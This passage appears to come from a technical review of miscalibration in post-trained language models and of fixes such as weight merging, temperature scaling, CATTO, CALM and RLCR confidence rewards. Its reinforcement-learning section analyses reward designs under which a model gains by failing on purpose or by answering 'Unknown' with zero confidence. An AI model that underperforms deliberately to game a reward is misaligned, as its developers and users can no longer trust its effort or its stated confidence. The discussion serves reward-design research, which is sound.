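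On questions with free-text answers, the chat template matters more. Across 22,267 factual questions, Huang, Li and colleagues counted the wrong answers whose mean token probability was at least 0.95. LLaMA-3-8B gave 18 such answers before post-training. After post-training, it gave 637 with its chat template and 108 with a plain prompt. The researchers attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but in their figures the weights account for barely more than half of it in Mistral-7B and less than half in LLaMA and Qwen3-8B.

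Part of this difference may come from uncertainty about format. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) treats an answer's probability as the chance that the model uses a given format multiplied by the chance of that answer within the format. If a model starts with a letter only half the time, but gives B a 90% chance when it does, it assigns the token "B" a probability of 45%. That figure understates the model's confidence in B because it includes uncertainty about format.

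Chat models are also worse calibrated than base models when they state their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage on each of the four options in turn, and the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for chat models. The percentage that chat models stated for an answer was 18 points lower on average when the answer appeared in the user's message than when the prompt presented it as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's turn is therefore a partial remedy that requires no training.

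Asking a model the same question repeatedly is less useful for detecting errors after post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, and in 68% of cases the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Disagreement among samples predicted errors fairly well in base models but barely better than chance in post-trained ones.

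### Moving the weights back towards the base model

Weight averaging, which reduced the loss of benchmark performance after RLHF, also recovers calibration, as Hu and colleagues show. In their results for Gemma-3-27B, $\lambda = 0$ is the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the post-trained one:

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4 | 0.04 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
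| 0.3 | 51.4 | 0.16 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.22 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.7 | 51.0 | 0.28 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
| 0.9 | 49.8 | 0.34 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 47.8 | 0.48 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

The midpoint beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, as did every other setting Hu and colleagues tried between the two, so a lucky choice of $\lambda$ is an unlikely explanation. They found larger gains in larger Gemma models, but size can't fully explain the gains, because the small Qwen2.5-3B gained five points over the better of its parents.

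The recovery is only partial. At the midpoint, Gemma's ECE was still about six times the base model's, and its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, had fallen by almost 29 points. The merged model is better than its parents only for someone who cares about exam questions and not about instructions. The setting of 0.9 looks more practical for Gemma, since it removed over a quarter of the calibration error and raised MMLU-Pro by two points while lowering IFEval by three. The same setting would be a poor choice for Llama-3.1-8B, because it cut ECE from 0.19 to 0.06 without changing accuracy but lowered IFEval from 73 to 39. Merging also undoes some safety training, and the merged models scored worse on a toxicity test.

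A simpler correction is temperature scaling, which makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing the scores they are computed from by a constant greater than one. This reduces the part of log loss due to miscalibration, but it needs labelled examples for each task and can't raise accuracy, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Merging does raise accuracy, so it must do more than rescale the scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves a model in a sharp minimum of its loss and that merging moves it to a flatter region, though they offer this as an interpretation and have no formal theory of the gain.

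### Which stage does the damage

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report is an early source for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine more recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Evidence about the separate stages of post-training therefore comes from open models.

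Two studies from 2023 disagree about which stage of post-training makes models overconfident. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues) found that instruction tuning made LLaMA-7B less calibrated, especially when another model had written the training data, and that RLHF changed little. The second study, by He and colleagues, followed two other pipelines on MMLU. In one, built on the same LLaMA model, confidence rose during both SFT and PPO. In the other, which turned Mistral-7B into the chat model Zephyr, confidence stayed the same during SFT and jumped during DPO.

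In later work, Nakkiran and colleagues found a DPO model badly miscalibrated and its SFT predecessor much less so, and Huang, Li and colleagues found many more confident errors after DPO than before it. But both studies used Mistral-7B models from the Zephyr family, as He and colleagues had. Because all three tested much the same recipe, they don't show that DPO is generally the stage at fault.

Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, gives a second view. Its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, which makes its stages easier to compare. Huang, Li and colleagues report how many of its answers had a mean token probability of at least 0.95, and the last column follows from their figures:

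| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RL with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

No single stage of post-training is responsible for the overconfidence. The 13.7-fold increase in confident errors that the paper highlights for this model sounds worse than it is, because the finished model also gave four times as many confident answers as the base model. The error rate among confident answers roughly tripled. The results should also be read with some caution because other tables in the paper contradict each other on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

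Most 2026 results on reinforcement learning with checkable answers show that it makes models more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO steadily raised its confidence, and its calibration error on a maths competition rose from 0.31 to 0.36 even as accuracy improved. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT but left the model overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. Its explanation is that nearly all of the starting model's sampled solutions already end in a highly confident answer, so reinforcement learning has no better-calibrated solutions to reward.

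How reliable a model's confidence appears also depends on when researchers measure it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a model trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it started to reason. Of the methods compared, its confidence after reasoning was the best guide to which solutions to trust.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT can seriously harm calibration, while *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) finds that SFT can repair it. The second study used three methods to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

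| Training added | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which can explain most of the improvement under GRPO but only about two thirds of it under DPO. Because the starting model was already overconfident, the experiment can't show that these two methods cause overconfidence, only that they failed to remove it.

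The results for SFT may conflict because its effect depends on the training data. Its loss is a proper scoring rule only for the text it trains on. Ordinary instruction data gives a fluent answer to almost every question, including questions the model couldn't have answered itself, so a model can lower its loss by answering everything confidently. Xie and colleagues instead trained on examples from the same tasks as the test, including some where the model had to judge whether its own answer was correct. On data like that, a model can lower its log loss only by matching its confidence to how often it is right.

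## Calibration terms in fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Xie and colleagues corrected a model's confidence with ordinary SFT on questions like those in the test. Other researchers add a loss term that targets calibration directly. But some of these terms have little to do with confidence, because "calibration" has two meanings in this research.

### Calibrated confidence and calibrated preferences

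So far, "calibrated" has meant that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In work on preference optimisation, it can also mean that a model's likelihoods match people's preferences, either in order or in scale.

SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, deals with order. It trains the model to make the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely than the rejected answer $y_l$ by a set margin $\delta$:

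$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_s \mid x)$$

The second term keeps an ordinary example answer $y_s$ likely, so that the model doesn't drift too far. With $\delta = 1$, the first term is zero once the preferred answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 75% and 25% meet this condition, as do 99.9% and 0.1%. The loss is the same whether the model's most likely answers are right 60% or 99% of the time.

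Cal-DPO deals with scale. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each answer a target, which keeps DPO from making both answers less likely. If $m(y)$ is again the amount by which training has raised an answer's log-probability, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m(y_w) - m(y_l)\big) + \Big(m(y_w) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(m(y_l) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

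Cal-DPO's squared terms pull the preferred answer above its starting probability and the rejected one below it. In a run on the UltraFeedback preferences, DPO made the preferred answers less likely than at the start, while Cal-DPO made them steadily more likely and gave better results on reasoning tests. Cal-DPO may therefore reduce one kind of alignment tax. But Xiao, Yuan and colleagues distinguish their aim from matching confidence to correctness, and the two can differ widely.

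Suppose a model initially gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each on a group of similar questions, and A is the correct and preferred answer to 70% of them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are +5 for a preferred answer and −5 for a rejected one, which average to +2 for A and −2 for B over the group. Meeting B's target cuts its probability from 50% to 7%, which leaves 93% for A. A's target can't be met because it would require a probability above 100%. The total loss is lowest when the model has about 93% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

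### Fine-tuning on exam questions

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) suspect that preference collapse carries over from preference pairs to exam questions, so that an aligned model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right. Their remedy starts from the aligned model because developers who download one often don't have the earlier versions.

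Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains a model on multiple-choice questions. It minimises the log loss of the correct letter $y$ given the question $x$, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so confident mistakes influence training the most.

The researchers trained four models on 3,000 questions from a medical exam, an elementary science collection and MMLU. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not in the training data. Three of the models had already been trained with DPO. The researchers describe the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, though the only training they mention for it is fine-tuning on users' conversations.

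| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE on ARC before | ECE on ARC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, and accuracy rose slightly in every model. Accuracy on ARC also rose, by 2 to 9 points.

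The models' ordinary answers changed less consistently. GPT-4 compared each model's answers from before and after the fine-tuning, and rated the new ones better in 62% of cases for OLMo and 52% for Tülu, but in only 46–47% for Vicuna and Mistral. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, every model stayed within 0.6 points of its original score. The fine-tuning evidently did little harm to chat quality, at least as judged by another model.

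### The two regimes

Xiao, Hou and colleagues define $a^*$ as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ is in the "calibratable" regime, where it can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy. Above $a^*$, it is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error must remain. If $a^*$ is 60%, for example, a model with 65% accuracy would have to lose accuracy to become perfectly calibrated.

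The second half follows from the definition. If a model with 65% accuracy were perfectly calibrated, $a^*$ would be at least 65%. It is harder to say where $a^*$ lies, and the researchers leave that open. Two of their theorems assume a model that can represent any probabilities, but such a model could give every right answer a probability of 100%. It would then be perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated, so $a^*$ would be 100% and no model could exceed it.

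A real network with limited capacity could have a lower $a^*$, but the limit applies to the network's own probabilities. A developer could still bring the ECE to zero by reporting the model's overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer, so high accuracy and a low ECE don't conflict in principle.

### Adding an explicit calibration term

For models above the threshold, the researchers add a term that penalises miscalibration. It needs a target probability for each question, which nobody knows, so they estimate it with a procedure modelled on expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting the model. Each round has three steps:

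1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer.
2. Measure the accuracy in each bin and make it the target for the top answer. If the model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 90–100% confidence, the target for those questions is 70%. The other options share the remaining 30% in their original order.
3. Update the model to reduce the log loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between its probabilities and the targets.

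The bins contain the questions the model trains on. If the model memorises the answers, its accuracy in each bin rises and so do the targets, even though its accuracy on new questions may not improve.

In these runs the model also trained to predict the question text, which made it much more accurate on the exam sources. The next table shows how the results depend on $\lambda$.

| Model | ECE, $\lambda=0$ | ECE, $\lambda=1$ | ECE, $\lambda=1.8$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=0$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=1$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=1.8$ |
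|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 89.6 | 83.4 | 43.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.105 | 83.2 | 60.2 | 38.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 88.5 | 85.1 | 49.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 42.2 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the setting the researchers recommend, the calibration term lowered accuracy in all four models and barely changed ECE in three of them. The fourth, Vicuna, became better calibrated but lost 23 points of accuracy. A weaker term ($\lambda = 0.4$) made calibration worse in every model. With the calibration term alone, the models guessed at random, with an ECE near zero and about 25% accuracy.

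The accuracy figures are puzzling. Models that had scored 62% or 63% reached about 90% after training on 3,000 questions. At $\lambda = 1$, they were still 15 to 19 points more accurate than the versions given simpler fine-tuning, but they did no better than those versions on ARC. Overlap between the training and test questions is one possible explanation.

### Whether the data or the objective did the work

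The large improvement in the first table came from runs with $\lambda = 0$, which omit the calibration term. Xiao, Hou and colleagues reported these runs because they found that including the term there gave similar results. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the answers to exam questions was therefore enough to restore calibration, which fits the earlier explanation that log loss is a proper scoring rule.

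The researchers explain the effect in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they say the model learns domain knowledge, for instance that polysaccharides rarely induce antibodies. In the appendix, they say it learns "patterns rather than knowledge", and that this is why its accuracy hardly changes. The second explanation fits the small accuracy gains better. The improvement on ARC also suggests that the model partly learned how confident to be when answering with a single letter, and that this applies to other exams in the same format.

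Suitable data alone isn't enough for good calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right letter slightly less than 100% probability, still left ECE between 0.10 and 0.19.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes four of the same researchers, raises more doubt. It tested calibration-aware fine-tuning again on the same four models, with questions from similar sources, and this time ECE was about 0.24 in every model. The results aren't directly comparable, because the later paper added an explicit calibration term to the log loss and used different training settings. But the new runs also reached higher accuracy than the original ones, by 2 to 12 points, so the models may simply have been trained more heavily. Log loss favours calibrated probabilities only while the model can't tell which answers are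 right. Once it has memorised the training questions, it can lower the loss further by becoming certain, and that certainty may carry over to new questions.

A useful control would be to train one copy of a model on exam questions from the test's field and another on exam questions from an unrelated field, stopping both at the same training loss. If both became equally well calibrated, the exam format would matter more than the field.

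### The CATTO loss

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent overconfidence during preference optimisation instead of repairing it afterwards. CATTO stands for Calibration Aware Token-level Training Objective. At each token, let $c$ be the probability of the model's most likely choice, and let $Z$ be 1 if that choice matches the reference text and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers want to minimise the average distance $|c - Z|$. If the true chance of a match is $z$, that average is

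$$\mathbb{E}\,|c - Z| = z(1-c) + (1-z)c = z + (1-2z)\,c$$

They state in an appendix that the expected error is lowest at $c = z$, where confidence equals the chance of being right. That is wrong, because the expected error is linear in $c$ and so has its minimum at one end of the range. With $z = 0.7$, it is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1. A model therefore minimises it by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so the loss is not a proper scoring rule. The Brier score differs only in squaring the distance, which moves the minimum to $c = z$.

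The paper also justifies the loss by proving that ECE cannot exceed this expected error. The proof is sound, but lowering this upper bound doesn't necessarily lower ECE. In the same example, raising confidence from 70% to 100% reduces the expected error from 0.42 to 0.30 but increases ECE from 0 to 0.30.

CATTO's actual loss replaces the unknown $z$ with a surrogate, computed from the probabilities of the reference token, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and of its strongest competitor, $p_{\text{other}}$:

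$$\tilde z = \sigma(p_{\text{ref}} - p_{\text{other}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\tilde z_t(1-c_t) + (1-\tilde z_t)\,c_t\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so $\tilde z$ always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, although the researchers describe it as close to 1 when the model is sure and right. It also doesn't estimate how often the model is right in similar cases, because it only compares the model's probabilities on this one token.

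The full objective adds the loss to DPO for both answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(y_l)\big]$$

For the rejected answer, $1 - \tilde z$ takes the place of $\tilde z$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the experiments.

### How a flawed loss could still help

On the preferred answer, the surrogate has the same fault as the original. If a model chooses between two options and is right 70% of the time, its average loss is lower at 100% confidence (0.41) than at 70% (0.48).

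The term for the rejected answer has the opposite effect. In CATTO's training data, each answer consists of reasoning followed by a label, such as a letter. The preferred answer ends in the right label and the rejected one in a wrong label. If the model would confidently give the same wrong label after the faulty reasoning, the loss lowers its confidence. If it would give the right label after sound reasoning, the loss raises its confidence. If the model can't distinguish sound from faulty reasoning, the two effects cancel, because every pair contains one of each.

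The combined term teaches the model to be more confident after good reasoning than after bad. This should help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it counteracts some overconfidence. But the term does not ensure that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

### CATTO's results

Parikh and colleagues started from one SFT version of Qwen3-4B and tested it on five tasks, all recast as multiple choice. RewardBench 2 and TL;DR involve predicting which answer or summary people prefer, SNLI and ANLI involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. They also tried replacing the CATTO term with binary cross-entropy, which pulls confidence towards $\tilde z$ itself.

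| Task | ECE, SFT | ECE, DPO | ECE, DPO + cross-entropy | ECE, DPO + CATTO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, DPO + CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 65.4 | 64.1 |
| SNLI | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 75.4 | 78.5 |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.225 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| TL;DR | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.260 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

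CATTO lowered ECE by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points compared with DPO, and accuracy rose by half a point on average. The model was still badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.15 or more on every task. DPO had hardly changed the SFT model's calibration on most tasks, so CATTO mainly reduced overconfidence from before preference optimisation.

The comparison with DPO is also unequal. DPO ran for six passes through its data, while CATTO ran for two passes on a sample of 500 pairs because the researchers found CATTO worked best with limited training. Huang, Li and colleagues showed that longer DPO training makes models more overconfident, so two passes of ordinary DPO on the same 500 pairs might have achieved some of the same improvement. The cross-entropy version, which also trained on 500 pairs, came within 0.5 to 1.7 points of CATTO, a small difference compared with the variation between the five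 runs of each method.

The researchers then trained on MMLU and tested on the other tasks, where CATTO lowered ECE by 1.5 to 10.4 points compared with DPO. These results are weak evidence for CATTO, because the models could barely do the tasks. The CATTO model chose the right one of two TL;DR summaries 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and scored 17% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%.

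Stronger evidence comes from a test that depends on how confidence ranks answers. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest confidence. The CATTO model then scored 83% on SNLI and 81% on ANLI, while the DPO model scored 68% and 69%, which is worse than its single best guess. CATTO also beat the cross-entropy version on all five tasks, by 2 to 6 points. One would expect this improvement from a loss that gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, without making the confidence values themselves accurate.

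### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is much cheaper, because it leaves the model's weights alone. With $s_i$ as the model's score for option $i$ and $\tau$ as the temperature, the corrected probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Developers choose $\tau$ by minimising log loss or ECE on a set of labelled questions. In the earlier example, the model is 99% confident on every yes-or-no question but right only 70% of the time, and $\tau = 5.4$ lowers its confidence to 70%. The correction can't raise accuracy, or separate easy questions from hard ones if the model was equally confident about both.

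In the experiments of Xiao, Hou and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced ECE to between 0.06 and 0.11 on familiar sources, and fine-tuning gave a lower ECE in all four models. However, this advantage depends partly on the number of bins used to measure ECE. With 14 bins instead of 10, temperature scaling gave the lower ECE for OLMo, and its ECE for that model on ARC was 0.027 instead of 0.116.

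CATTO's authors had little success with it. Temperature scaling lowered the SFT model's ECE by only 0.3 to 1.6 points on the five tasks.

The main weakness of temperature scaling is that a temperature chosen for one kind of question may not suit another. Jin and colleagues chose a temperature using Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and applied it to exam questions. That temperature improved calibration in two models and worsened it in the other two.

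### Choosing the correction during training

Jin and colleagues therefore build the correction into training. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and shift instead of one shared temperature. It then solves two problems, one inside the other, which is why they call it bilevel:

- The inner problem trains the model's weights to minimise log loss on labelled examples, given the current scales and shifts.
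- The outer problem adjusts the scales and shifts to make the model's probabilities as spread out as possible on held-out questions, without using their answers.

Solving the inner problem fully after every outer adjustment would take far too much computation for a large model. The researchers instead run a few inner training steps, estimate how far the loss is from the best achievable, and choose an update that spreads out the probabilities while closing that gap.

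CALM's outer objective measures entropy, not calibration. Spreading out an overconfident model's probabilities moves its confidence in the right direction, but the objective doesn't set a stopping point. The inner problem is meant to limit this spreading, but if the weights could adapt perfectly, they would cancel any change in the scales and shifts, and the outer problem would have no effect. CALM must therefore depend on the inner training being incomplete or the model being limited. The training settings were also chosen for the lowest ECE among those that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy, so labelled answers helped determine how far the probabilities were spread.

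The next table shows ECE and accuracy on exam questions after training on Alpaca:

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, calibration-aware fine-tuning | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
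| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8 | 51.6 |

CALM gave the lowest ECE in three of the four models and improved on the original in all four, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by eight points. The results for Tülu and Mistral also varied considerably between runs.

When the training questions came from the same sources as the test, temperature scaling calibrated every model better than CALM did, with an ECE of 0.02 to 0.06 compared with 0.04 to 0.25. CALM also raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points, which temperature scaling can't do. A developer who knows what questions a model will be asked, and has labelled examples of them, gets better calibration from temperature scaling, which also takes less compute.

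Jin and colleagues also tested free-text answers, training on one set of factual questions and testing on another. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. CALM lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. The original models were already fairly well calibrated on this test, so there was less error to remove.

### The missing measurement of perplexity

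The main results for calibration-aware fine-tuning, CATTO and CALM don't include perplexity on held-out text, so they can't show whether correcting a model's confidence also makes it better at predicting language. Better calibration on exam questions should lower the log loss on the answer letter, but that is one token in a fixed format, and the same training could raise the loss on news reports or novels.

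The nearest evidence is CALM's effect on five tests of common sense and science, which score each option by the probability the model gives to its text. Training with CALM on exam questions left average scores unchanged or raised them by up to 0.6 points. Training with it on Alpaca lowered Tülu's average by 5.8 points and Mistral's by 2.1, so calibration training can itself reduce performance.

Temperature scaling would be a good baseline for a perplexity test. A temperature of 1 leaves the model unchanged, so the best temperature for a sample of ordinary text can't raise the model's log loss on that sample. If an aligned model's probabilities are too sharp, temperature scaling would improve them with very little computation. A calibration objective would have to achieve a lower log loss than this baseline on new text to show that it had improved the model's predictions by more than rescaling.

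## Rewarding accurate confidence in reinforcement learning

The calibration terms covered so far adjust the probabilities a model gives to its words. In reinforcement learning, developers can instead have the model state its confidence with each answer and make the reward depend on both.

### Why the usual reward encourages guessing

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance receives 0, so guessing always scores at least as well. If the model also states a confidence, that number has no effect on the reward, so training does not push it toward accuracy.

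The same reward also pushes the model's probabilities towards certainty, as in the earlier 60/40 example. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an alternative for models that choose from a fixed list. If the model picks option $a$, which it gave probability $p_a$, the reward is $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. If A is right on 70% of similar questions and B on 30%, both options earn zero on average once the model gives them those probabilities, and training stops favouring A. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the Brier score.

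This doesn't carry over easily to a reasoning model, which writes a long solution and could end with any of countless answers. Asking the model to state a single number is more practical.

### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

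$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears when the model reports $q = p$. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.40. The highest possible average is $p^2$, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right.

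The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Adding a correctness reward doesn't always fix this. If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, an honest 50% answer earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$ on average, and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. A model would then do better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

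### Which rewards keep a model trying

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out the general condition. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If honest reporting is optimal, the best average reward is

$$E(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p), \qquad E'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

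A better chance of being right therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer scores higher than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so a designer only has to check there. RLCR just passes, because both rewards are 0 at that point. Doubling the Brier penalty makes $f(0) = -1$ and $g(0) = 0$, which fails. The log score also fails, because $f(0)$ is minus infinity, but a designer can fix this by giving it a small weight and limiting how extreme the stated confidence can be.

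These rewards can also be interpreted as a set of quizzes. In a quiz with threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Stating a confidence of $q$ under RLCR is equivalent to answering in every quiz with a threshold below $q$ and abstaining in the rest, with lower thresholds weighted more heavily.

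Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. In their version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, some passages are missing, which makes some questions much harder. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
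| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. Models trained with the faulty rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The theory predicts which rewards can encourage this behaviour, but not when it will appear. The double penalty should make a model stop trying to answer questions when its chance of being right is below 50%, yet accuracy barely changed on hard BigMath problems and fell to zero even on easy DeepMath ones.

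Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that passes, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. That reward punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, while RLCR punishes both equally. In most of the experiments, models' confidence moved in the direction you would expect from such differences in punishment.

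### How well RLCR calibrates

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, also with some of the relevant passages removed, and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets. They compared RLCR with the usual correctness reward and with several ways of getting a confidence from the model trained on that reward:

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks ECE | Other tasks AUROC |
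|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, second model as classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

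RLCR gave the lowest calibration error on both sets of tasks. On HotpotQA, the next-best method used a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether answers were right, which requires considerable extra computation. But RLCR's average calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21. When the RLCR model gave contradictory answers to the same question, its confidences in them also sometimes added up to more than 100%.

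The token probabilities did badly on ECE because a reasoning model has usually reached its answer before writing it down, so it gives the final tokens probabilities close to 1. The token probabilities still ranked right and wrong HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, so rescaling them with labelled examples might have been a stronger baseline.

RLCR's lead was smaller when training used 15,000 maths problems. On maths tests, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward. But the classifier also reached 0.10, and its AUROC was higher than RLCR's (0.78 compared with 0.67).

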